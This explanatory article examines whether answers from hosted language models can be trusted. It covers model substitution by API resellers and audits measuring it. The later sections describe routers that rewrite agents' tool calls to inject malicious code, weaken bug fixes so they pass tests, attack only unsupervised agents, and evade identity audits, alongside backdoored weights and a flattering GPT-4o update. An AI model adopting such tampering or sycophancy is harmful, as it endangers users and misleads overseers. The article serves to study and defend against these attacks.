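# Can a model's outputs be trusted when the model may be impersonated or replaced?

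## What does a user take on trust when a model answers?

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of learned numbers, called weights, to choose each piece. The biggest models need more hardware than most of their users own, so people usually reach them over a network. A company, called the provider, runs the model on its own or rented machines. The user's application sends a question and gets text back through the provider's API (application programming interface), which is the entry point for other programs.

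Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that users choose and pay for model services based on advertised specifications such as a model's size or benchmark scores. The answer a user receives usually carries no proof of which model wrote it. The provider could have run a cheaper model, someone could have rewritten the answer before it reached the user, or another program could have impersonated the provider.

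The *claimed model* is the model a service's operator says it is running, and the *served model* is the one that produced the answer. *Substitution* means serving a model other than the claimed one without saying so. *Impersonation* means answering while posing as another provider or model, and *tampering* means changing a model's weights, instructions or answers without authorization.

### The path of a request

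When a developer's coding assistant needs a command to install a software package, it puts the question in a request with a model name, any instructions, a list of tools the model may use and some generation settings. It sends the request to an endpoint, the network address where a service accepts requests for a model.

The endpoint may belong to the provider or to a router (also called a gateway or relay), a service that receives requests for models and passes them on to providers. People use routers for lower prices, easier payment or access to models that are unavailable in their region (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Routers also let a program switch providers by changing only the endpoint (Xie, Wu and colleagues, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). One open-source router, New API, has reached 1.25 million pulls, or downloads of its packaged form (*Where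 Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, 2026). Some routers are shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to a proprietary model without disclosing how they obtain it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits whether such services deliver the models they advertise.

The router checks the developer's key, selects one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. A request may pass through several routers in a row. Wu and colleagues observe that the final response may then reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it.

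The chain ends at an inference server, software that loads a model's weights into memory and uses them to compute answers. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* documents one such program, vLLM. The operator launches the server and loads the model with a single command, using options the operator sets. The operator often also adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's text and which the user normally does not see.

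The server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is" it might give "Canberra" 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07 (invented figures). The server then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The settings control the sampling. At a "temperature" of zero, for example, the server always takes the most probable token. With plain sampling, this model would answer "Sydney" about once in fourteen tries.

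Models have distinct habits when picking random numbers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked each model 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5's were concentrated on 47 and Llama 3.3's on 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

Some APIs return each token with its log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.07, their log probabilities are about −0.11 and −2.66. (Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a whole answer, which is a product over its tokens, into a sum.) If two models both answer "Canberra" but one gave it a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.55, only the log probabilities would show the difference. In March 2025, according to a survey by Cai and colleagues,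 OpenAI's API could return log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

The finished text then returns along the same path, with a model name and a token count. A router controls both fields, so a user can't rely on either to detect a dishonest router.

### What the encrypted connection authenticates

The connection between the application and the endpoint normally uses TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that also protects web pages. *Service Identity in TLS* (Saint-Andre and Salz, 2023) describes how the client authenticates the server's domain name. The client compares the name it expects, say bigcompany.example, with the name in the server's certificate, which comes from a certification authority. If they match, the client knows it has reached a server entitled to use that domain name, and encryption then protects the traffic between the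 two machines.

A certificate check confirms only the domain name. The standard doesn't cover the rest of the web address, including the path after the domain name, and a certificate contains nothing about the program or the weights behind the server. A swindler who registers a similar-looking domain can get a valid certificate for it.

When a developer reaches a model through a router, the developer's TLS session ends at the router, which opens a separate session to the provider. Both connections are encrypted, but the router holds the whole exchange in plaintext. Xie and colleagues stress that such routers work this way by design. A cryptographic check from client to model would remedy this, but Liu, Shou and colleagues reported in *Your Agent Is Mine* in April 2026 that no provider enforced one.

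The model name in the request doesn't establish which model answers, because it is only a label that the operator can assign. In the configuration file of LiteLLM, a widely used router program, the operator pairs a public name ("my-model" in the documentation's example) with whichever model will answer. The inference server vLLM has a similar option, explained in the forum thread *"served-model-name" and "model"*, for choosing the name that the API displays. These settings have honest uses, such as keeping a stable name while the system behind it changes.

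Asking the model to identify itself is no better. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models the system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", and identity questions became far less reliable at revealing the real family. Even without that prompt, the models gave only a family name and a developer. Fewer than 5% of attempts to get technical details, such as the number of parameters, succeeded.

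### Origin, identity and integrity

The user's worry involves three questions: who sent the answer (*origin*), which model computed it (*identity*), and whether anyone changed the request, the instructions, the weights or the answer without authority (*integrity*). A good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others.

A user can be wrong about an output's origin even when the model is genuine. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 output. A customer whose router draws on such a key may get real, unaltered GPT-5.4 output from a party with no right to supply it.

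For identity, an example comes from OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which describes automated classifiers that look for suspicious cyber activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex and route high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. A developer whose request is rerouted has reached the right company over an intact connection, but a different model answers. OpenAI discloses the practice and shows the responding model in its request logs, so this is not substitution as defined above. Anthropic's Claude API can similarly rerun a refused request on another model, and the response names the model that answered. Such rerouting can matter even to professional testers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Claude Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index.

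Integrity can fail even when origin and identity are as claimed. For example, a developer knowingly uses a router, the certificate is valid, the provider runs the claimed model, and the model suggests the right install command. The router then replaces the package name with that of a malicious look-alike. Xie and colleagues note that the altered command still has the correct format and that the client never sees the original. Liu and colleagues caught 9 of 428 routers injecting malicious code.

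What can go wrong depends largely on where the attacker sits.

| Attacker's position | What it can change | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fake endpoint | Everything the user receives: it can answer with any model, or pass requests to the real one and edit the replies | Origin first, and with it identity and integrity |
| Router | The request, the instructions, the choice of model, the answer, the reported model name and token counts | Identity and integrity; also whether the named provider took part at all |
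| The provider itself | The served model, its precision, the system prompt, the sampling settings, any log probabilities it reports | Identity |
| Insider or hosting company | The weights in memory, the system prompt or the answers, behind the provider's back | Integrity, and identity if the weights change |
| Whoever publishes or stores the weights | The model files, before the provider loads them | Integrity of the weights, and whether they are the model whose name they bear |

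The last two rows describe cases in which an honest provider is also a victim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that models on public hubs, the websites where developers share weights, can contain malicious behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. A provider that loads such a model unknowingly serves it to users, and every check on the connection still passes.

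The provider is the difficult case because it has both the means and a motive to substitute a model. Large models are expensive to run, and a provider can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits. If an 8-bit format covers the range from −1 to 1 with the whole numbers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.7364 becomes 94/127, or about 0.7402. For a model with 70 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the memory for the weights from 140 to 70 gigabytes. The quantized model keeps much of its ability, but its output probabilities shift slightly. The probability of "Canberra", for example, might drop from 0.90 to 0.89. Substitution can also have more ordinary causes, such as moving requests to a less busy variant when the requested one is overloaded.

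Cai and colleagues state the honest case as an equation,

$$P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x),$$

which should hold for every prompt $x$ that the user might send. Here $P_{spec}$ is the probability that the claimed model gives the output $y$, and $P_{actual}$ is the same probability for whatever the provider really runs. The difficulty is that the user sees neither side, only individual draws from $P_{actual}$. A single "Sydney" fits both the original and the quantized model. An auditor therefore needs many answers, and usually a *reference model* too, a trusted copy or official endpoint of the claimed model to compare them against. Such comparisons have turned up real discrepancies: Bruckner cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models deviated from the published weights.

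### Digests, signatures and commitments

Cryptography offers stronger tools than comparison, though each settles a narrower matter than its reputation suggests.

A *digest* is a short value that a hash function computes from a file of any size. With the hash function SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one weight in a file of many gigabytes changes the digest just as much, and finding a second file with the same digest is infeasible. But the user must get the correct digest from a safe source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the digest printed beside it.

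A *digital signature* lets a user check that an answer came from the provider and was not altered on the way. The provider signs the answer with a private key and publishes the matching public key. If a router changes a signed answer from "take 5 mg" to "take 50 mg", anyone with the public key can detect that the signature no longer matches. Under the usual security standard, even an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice must be unable to produce a valid signature for a new message. The user still has to trust that the public key belongs to the provider and that nobody has stolen the private key.

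A *commitment* lets someone fix hidden data now and reveal it later. To commit to a coin-toss guess, a player writes "heads" followed by a long random number and publishes the digest of the whole text. The opponent cannot read the guess from the digest, and the player cannot later switch to "tails". Without the random number, the opponent could compute the digests of both words and compare them with the published one. A provider can commit to secret weights in the same way. The commitment fixes one set of weights, but showing that those weights produced a given answer requires either a further proof or an *attestation*, a statement signed by hardware about the software it has loaded.

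### An authentic answer can still be wrong

A signature can show which model an answer came from, but not whether the answer is correct. If the genuine model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.07 when asked for the capital of Australia, it will sometimes answer "Sydney", and the signature on that answer will still verify.

It still matters which model answered, because what people know about a model from benchmarks, safety tests or their own experience may not apply to another one. Cai and colleagues describe a researcher who relies on a model's advertised capabilities but unknowingly gets results from a weaker model, which may invalidate the findings.

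An answer can come from the authentic model and still be wrong, as Wu and colleagues' measurements incidentally show. They picked questions that the official GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 had already answered correctly in at least two of three trials. When they asked these questions again in the first round of the study, the official endpoints still missed some. Astra scored between 95.2% and 99.2% across the batches, and Opus between 96.8% and 100%. One relay selling Opus got every question right while the official endpoint scored 96.8%, a gap small enough to be chance.

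## How often is a different model served, and when is that deceit?

The fullest public count of substituted models comes from *Real Money, Fake Models*, a paper from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Between September and December 2025, a team there audited shadow APIs that it found in the code researchers publish with their papers.

The team found 2,113 papers with public code among those accepted in 2024 by two large conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for language processing. Of these projects, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, noted any new addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. In total, they found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

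The team counted a service only if it sold access on its own credentials and did not document where its answers came from. This excluded Microsoft's Azure and the router OpenRouter, which disclose their routes. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four had shut down by the time the team wrote up its results.

### Eleven mismatches at 24 endpoints

The team audited three of the services in depth, labelled A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and they sold models from the three families under study: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. The team tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints. Service E openly labels some cheap variants as "distilled" (trained to imitate another model) or reverse-engineered, so the team bought only variants that E described as official.

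The main check used LLMmap, a tool that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the best match was a model other than the claimed one. At three more (12.5%), the best match was the claimed model, but the endpoint's answers were over 1.25 times as far from the stored pattern as the official API's answers were.

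| Claimed model | Best match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, a close relative | A |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
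| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

The matches with small open models fit the usual pattern of a seller charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. The matches with a newer or larger model from the same family don't fit it, because that swap would raise the seller's costs. Google charges more for Gemini-2.5-flash than for 2.0, and OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. The tool may have confused closely related models, or the seller may have mapped an old name to a newer model. The audit describes service A's Gemini endpoint as a cheaper model sold at about seven times the official price. The markup is real, but in the audit's own price table the matched model costs more than the advertised one.

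Services A and E sell DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner as one model, V3.2, with step-by-step "thinking" switched off or on. An endpoint sold as Reasoner that answers like Chat may therefore be running the right model with thinking switched off. The customer still loses a lot of accuracy. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Reasoner's accuracy at service A was 38.89 percentage points lower than through the official API.

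The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B probably differed from official GPT-5 in some way, but the evidence that they served GLM in particular is weak. They scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below official GPT-5 on AIME, and a model with nine billion weights is unlikely to come that close. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, got 3.33% on the same problems when the team tested it alone. LLMmap can only return one of the 60 models in its database, so it may have returned the nearest match for a model that wasn't in it.

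How much of the 45.83% could be error in the tool? The team built six endpoints of its own to find out. Three served the claimed model and three did not: GLM-4-9B answered as GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash as 2.0, and DeepSeek-Chat as Reasoner. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. If a share $p$ of endpoints really substitutes, the tool should therefore flag

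$$0.95\,p + 0.03\,(1-p)$$

of them. Setting this equal to 0.4583 gives $p \approx 0.466$, or about 11.2 endpoints out of 24, so the correction hardly changes the count. It does assume that the error rates carry over to real services, which is optimistic. Every substitute in the trial was in LLMmap's database, and no trial endpoint served the right model with an added prompt or altered settings.

As a second check, the team used model equality testing, which statistically compares two sets of answers. In the trial, it flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions. It found a significant difference between the shadow services and the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons.

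### The right fingerprint with half the accuracy

At all three services, the endpoint sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model. The team then tested it on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's own API answered 83.82% correctly, while the shadow services averaged 36.95%. On a set of legal questions, the shadow services scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower than Google's API.

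The audit conjectures that the sellers ran the genuine model with its thinking switched off or cut short, which would save money and leave the fingerprint intact. But less thinking should also affect performance on competition mathematics, and the equality test found no significant difference on AIME between any of the three endpoints and Google's. The test misses nearly a fifth of substitutions, so this result counts against the conjecture but doesn't rule it out. The audit also mentions badly set parameters, truncated input and undisclosed rewriting of prompts as other possible explanations.

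The three services failed almost identically. On MedQA, each service and Google were both right or both wrong on between 49.57% and 49.65% of questions. Operators cutting costs independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. Shared router software can't explain the similarity, since E runs the open-source New API and the other two run no such package. The three might have a common supplier, or they might have handled some feature of the audit's requests in the same way. The team says that performance figures alone cannot establish the cause.

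*Real Money, Fake Models* cautions that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is behind an endpoint. Its results cover three services during one autumn, not the other 14, and an endpoint that passed may have changed models the next day. The paper defines a "deceptive model claim" as a mismatch between what the seller advertises and what the fingerprint indicates, whatever the operator intended, so a mismatch caused by a misconfigured router would count.

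Ordinary use may not reveal a swap. A customer who asked service H routine questions could have gone months without noticing that it had apparently replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. They differed substantially only on AIME, a math competition, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%.

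Researchers have more to lose. The team ran known attacks against the models' safety training and had a second model score how harmful the answers were. For one attack on Gemini-2.5-flash, the official API's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow services' answers about 0.67. A safety paper based on any of these shadow services would have made the official model look safer than it is.

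### Why other audits found less

Established companies have failed such checks as well. In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with answers from reference models that the researchers ran themselves, using the weights that Meta publishes. Nine companies ran the endpoints, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity. The researchers flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from the reference model's at both full and 16-bit precision.

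Eleven endpoints failed, including all four at Perplexity and three at Amazon. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo is. That doesn't necessarily mean Perplexity served another model, because the endpoint's answers were noticeably less varied, which a sampling setting can cause. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect outputs. Together AI disclosed quantization and passed every test. Fireworks AI disclosed semantic caching (reusing a stored answer for a question with a similar meaning), and one of its endpoints failed. Gao and colleagues declare that Liang co-founded Together AI, and say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

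BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports a much lower figure. The company probed 171 reseller endpoints 625 times over two weeks in April 2026. Ten endpoints showed at least one sign of substitution, and of the 149 with enough data, two showed it persistently. BazaarLink states in its *llm-api.net relay probe report* that it sells AI API services itself and is "therefore a market participant", so it could gain from making competitors look bad or its own trade look respectable.

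Its validation is also thin. The method caught 17 of 18 staged substitutions and raised no false alarms on six genuine models. But six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method with a 39% rate would still raise no alarms on six about one time in twenty. If the true rate were only 5%, the company should expect eight or nine false alarms among 171 honest endpoints, which is nearly what it found. The method could also miss substitutions, because, as BazaarLink concedes, a reseller may route test traffic differently from its customers' requests.

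In July 2026, Bruckner compared companies that serve the same model through OpenRouter. Ten of the 34 pairs differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. He suggests updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations.

| Audit | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | Three shadow APIs, late 2025 | Best match is another model | 11 of 24 (46%) |
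| Gao and colleagues | Nine companies hosting Llama, 2024 | Answers differ from Meta's weights | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| BazaarLink | Resellers, April 2026 | Any sign of substitution | 10 of 171 (6%) |
| BazaarLink | The same resellers | Persistent signs | 2 of 149 (1%) |
| Bruckner | Hosts on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Two hosts of one model differ strongly | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The figures in the right-hand column can't meaningfully be averaged or read as a trend, because the audits count different things. The CISPA team counts each model at each service as an endpoint, while BazaarLink counts each web address as one, though many models may be sold through it. By BazaarLink's method, the CISPA result would be three out of three, since each service had at least one mismatch. All 24 CISPA endpoints also come from just three operators, so they are a poor sample of the market, however accurate the test.

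The tests also differ in what they detect. Gao and colleagues' method can flag a heavily quantized Llama even though it is still Llama, while LLMmap might well not flag it. None of the audits weights its endpoints by traffic, so they don't show what share of answers comes from the wrong model.

A seller can also make detection less likely by substituting the model only some of the time. If an endpoint sends 5% of requests to a substitute, an auditor who asks 24 questions has a $0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$ chance of never reaching it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting endpoints that divert only 5–10% of traffic, provided the two models differ strongly. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and rejected no genuine model.

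### How a relay makes money

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't sell everywhere. OpenAI's API, for example, isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Payment barriers and official prices keep out other customers. Most of the relays the CISPA team found take Alipay or WeChat, and the money usually goes to a private individual. OpenAI's terms forbid reselling API keys, so a customer whose relay cheats has little hope of redress from the relay or from OpenAI.

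At the audit's prices, a million input tokens and a million output tokens cost \$11.25 on OpenAI's official GPT-5. Service E charged \$8.03 for the same amount. If E bought those tokens at list price, it would lose \$3.22, so it needs cheaper supply or a cheaper model. Serving GPT-5-mini instead, bought at list price for \$2.25, would earn it \$5.78. This example only illustrates the incentive. E's GPT-5 endpoint failed the fingerprint check, but nothing indicated that it was serving GPT-5-mini.

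Relays can get cheaper access to models through bulk discounts or crime. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes relays that use accounts opened with stolen credit cards. It also describes relays that earn extra money by keeping their users' requests and selling the logs, which make good training data for other models. A relay that profits from the logs can afford to sell access to the real model below cost, and it would then pass every test in the table above.

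More expensive services don't appear to be more honest. Across the 24 endpoints, the CISPA team found no significant relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy. The team's claim that this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful is too strong for 24 data points, but the result does mean that buyers can't rely on price. The team compares the trade to a market for "lemons", the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Buyers who can't tell good from bad won't pay extra for good, so honest sellers struggle to cover their costs. Some relays now put "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, but buyers have to take those on trust too.

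### Four meanings of "the same model"

Whether a mismatch is deceit depends on what the seller promised, and a seller who names a model commits to less than it seems. The name might mean the same weights, so that a digest of the files would match, or the same configuration, which adds the system prompt, sampling settings, filters, software and hardware. A statistician would ask for the same output distribution, with every answer as probable as it would be from the claimed model. Most customers probably want the same quality on their own tasks.

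These standards disagree in ordinary cases.

| Case | Same weights? | Same configuration? | Same output distribution? | Same quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | No, but rounded from them | No | No, usually a small shift | Often close |
| Changed hidden prompt | Yes | No | No | Better or worse |
| Disclosed fallback to another model | No | No | No | Often lower on hard tasks |
| Accidental fault | Usually | No | No | Lower while it lasts |

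Requiring the same configuration is too strict a test of honesty. No row meets that requirement, and a provider would also violate it by replacing a graphics card with a newer type. Requiring only the same quality is too loose, because Qwen2.5-7B would then pass for GPT-4o-mini with anyone who only asks science questions.

The output distribution looks like the best compromise because it covers everything a user could observe in the answers, but it needs a tolerance. Bruckner measured the distance between models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was typically 0.140 between two batches of answers from the same deployment, 0.227 between two companies serving the same model, and 0.463 between two different models. An auditor who allowed no more than 0.140 would accuse many honest hosts. Gao and colleagues set their own tolerance by accepting either of two precisions as genuine, and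 a different convention could have changed the number of failures.

A seller deceives a customer when it says which model is answering, knows that this is false or doesn't care whether it is true, and lets the customer rely on it. Measuring outputs can't establish deceit. By this definition, a host that sells "Llama, 8-bit" is honest and one that sells the same copy as full precision is not, although their answers are identical. A host that advertises plain "Llama" without stating the precision falls in between. The fairest standard for that case is what its customers reasonably expect, which for someone running a benchmark is Meta's published weights.

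Hidden prompts are harder to judge. Chat apps normally run with one, and their makers revise it without renaming the model, so users haven't been promised a particular prompt. A developer who sends instructions through an API, however, usually expects to know what the model has been told. If a relay secretly adds text to shorten the answers and save tokens, the developer isn't getting what the relay sold, even though the weights are genuine.

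A disclosed fallback, such as OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests, serves a different model without deceiving anyone. But a router that always fills in the model name the customer requested can hide the fallback from them, perhaps without its operator noticing. According to Bruckner, aggregators also acknowledge that their upstream hosts quantize to different degrees, so a customer who specifies only the model may get a different precision from one request to the next.

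### Faults that look like cheating

In August and early September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three overlapping faults. The first sent requests to servers meant for a different length of input. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). The second, a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, corrupted answers from three models, in Sonnet's case from 25 August to 2 September. The third, a compiler bug in the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

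The misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups tended to go there too. One user could therefore have problems all week while a colleague had none. An auditor who drew all samples from one session would have found either a serious fault or no fault.

According to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September, 18 days after introducing the wrong TPU setting, that it had identified the causes. During those days, a careful outside auditor could have correctly found that Claude's answers had changed, but could not have told whether the cause was a bug or a decision to save money. In a blog post titled *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes the denial credible, but customers had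 no way to check it.

### When honest maintenance breaks the link

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that such cases are normal for hosted AI. A security warning about ordinary software lists the affected versions, so anyone can check whether theirs is among them. A hosted model's name doesn't allow this check, because the provider keeps changing what runs under that name, for good reasons.

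They put this formally. Let $i$ be a name, and let $c$ be the context of a request, such as its time, its place and the user's account. Write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that answers. The name is stable over a set of contexts $C$ if

$$r(i;c) = r(i;c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C.$$

Suppose a tester reports in March that a model refuses to help with a certain crime. If the model's name refers to the same configuration through June, the claim is *bound*, and a reader in June can rely on the report. The claim is *unbound* if the configuration changed in April. It may still be true of the system the tester saw, but nobody can find that system again. If a second team then fails to replicate the result in June, that could mean that the tester was wrong, that the second team worked differently, or that the model had changed.

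In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the update within four days. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so anyone who evaluated the model's personality that month would have had trouble saying which version the results described.

To test whether a provider's own labels help identify the model being served, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 values of OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code in each response that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. This code is unrelated to fingerprints taken from a model's answers. They sent one fixed prompt from one account, under six model names, between March and May 2026. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and the most common appeared in 7.2% of its responses. Dated model names, which developers use to request a fixed version, were only slightly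 more consistent. The most consistent of these, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37 codes, and the most common appeared in 18.8% of its responses.

This shows that the code is useless as a stable reference, but it is weaker evidence that the models themselves kept changing. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code means, and a new value might reflect a different server or a software patch that doesn't change the answers. The definition of an unstable name requires a *materially* different configuration, and the experiment did not measure whether the answers differed.

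The argument does widen the idea of deceit to cover a provider that changes a model and tunes the new version to give the old answers on tests that auditors are known to use. The provider would say it had substituted nothing, since it regards both versions as the same product, but it would still have misled everyone who relied on the audit.

Better records are the sensible response to model changes that aren't meant to deceive. The CISPA team asks researchers to publish the endpoint's address, the claimed version, the date and the price tier, and to keep the raw responses. It also suggests repeating a few fingerprint questions every day, or every few thousand requests, so that a change in the middle of a study shows up in the data.

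## What can a fake endpoint or a dishonest router do to the answers?

A router can do more than sell a cheap model under an expensive name. It can also change requests and answers, because it holds them as readable text between its two encrypted connections. Customers accept that a router reads their requests, since it needs to see where to send them. They never agree to let it rewrite the text, but no technical barrier stops a router that can read the text from changing it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "response-path integrity gap" and stresses that it exists even when the router is honest.

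Many users are in this position. Luo and colleagues looked at 25 popular applications in which a user might reasonably choose the endpoint, and 23 accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address. A request can also pass through more companies than the user knows. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller, which buys from an aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter to the company hosting the model. All four companies have the plaintext, though the developer chose only the reseller.

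### When software acts on the answer

An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop. The model returns text and often a *tool call*, a structured instruction to run a command, edit a file or use some other program. The agent carries out the instruction, then calls the model again with the result to get the next step.

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to 3 p.m. on Friday. The model returns the sentence "I'm moving your appointment to 3 p.m." and a tool call that sets the calendar entry to 15:00. If a router changes the sentence to "4 p.m.", the calendar is still right and the user may notice the error. If it changes the tool call to 16:00 instead, the user reads the correct time but misses the appointment. The calendar's confirmation returns to the model through the same router, which can change 16:00 back to 15:00, so the model can't detect the change either.

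Luo and colleagues write a response as $r = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the text a person reads and $c$ is the part the agent executes. On a direct connection, the agent can assume that $c$ came from the model. Agents make the same assumption when the response passes through a router, so they will run any altered $c'$ in the correct format just as they would have run $c$.

With a coding agent, $c$ may be a command on the developer's computer or a change to a product's source code. Luo and colleagues built a router that intercepted bug fixes on their way to the agent and weakened them. The fixes were for Django, a widely used web framework. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix passed the public tests, so the bug would have looked repaired to the developer, but it failed a hidden security check.

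Their router also had the genuine model rewrite the surrounding explanation to suit the altered code. They argue that no statistical audit of the text could then find the tampering. That claim is a little too strong. The rewritten text is the model's answer to a different prompt, so an auditor who repeated one prompt often enough might detect a shift. But a router that alters only selected requests would leave the auditor's prompts alone, and every test of the model's identity would then correctly show that the genuine model was answering.

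The July 2026 study *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 hand-written malicious injections. These had four levels of subtlety, from crude replacement of the answer to text regenerated to look natural. Without extra protection, the agents successfully defended themselves against none of the injections. The researchers controlled the router, so the result shows how vulnerable the agents are, not how often anyone attacks them.

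### What 428 routers did

To look for real attacks, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about the full paper, describes how the team tested the routers. The team opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an environment that keeps commands from doing damage outside it. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call it received, while the sandbox recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious runs. The team counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

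The researchers also sent bait through the routers. It included working credentials for Amazon's cloud service, which they monitored for use by anyone else, and the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ether.

| What the router did | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
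| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are also among the eight in the first. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A customer who tested either router with a dozen ordinary questions would have found nothing wrong.

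These counts are probably too low for the routers in the sample. The team could send only a limited number of requests, and some routers may have misbehaved only under conditions that those requests never met. The team would also have missed a router that copied a credential and kept it for later. The sample does not represent the whole market, because most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The figures also do not show whether paid routers are safer, since one bad router in 28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

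A later study by Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions from 20 relays and found no confirmed injections. The two results are compatible. If 9 in 428 relays inject code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time, however many responses the researchers collected from each relay. Wu and colleagues also excluded relays that took only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, and they sent single requests with no credentials or running agent to exploit.

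The researchers did find other irregularities. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, but no longer did so in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The extra tokens could come from hidden instructions that the relay added to the request or from false accounting, and the customer can't tell which. One relay where the researchers could check their balance charged them for the extra tokens.

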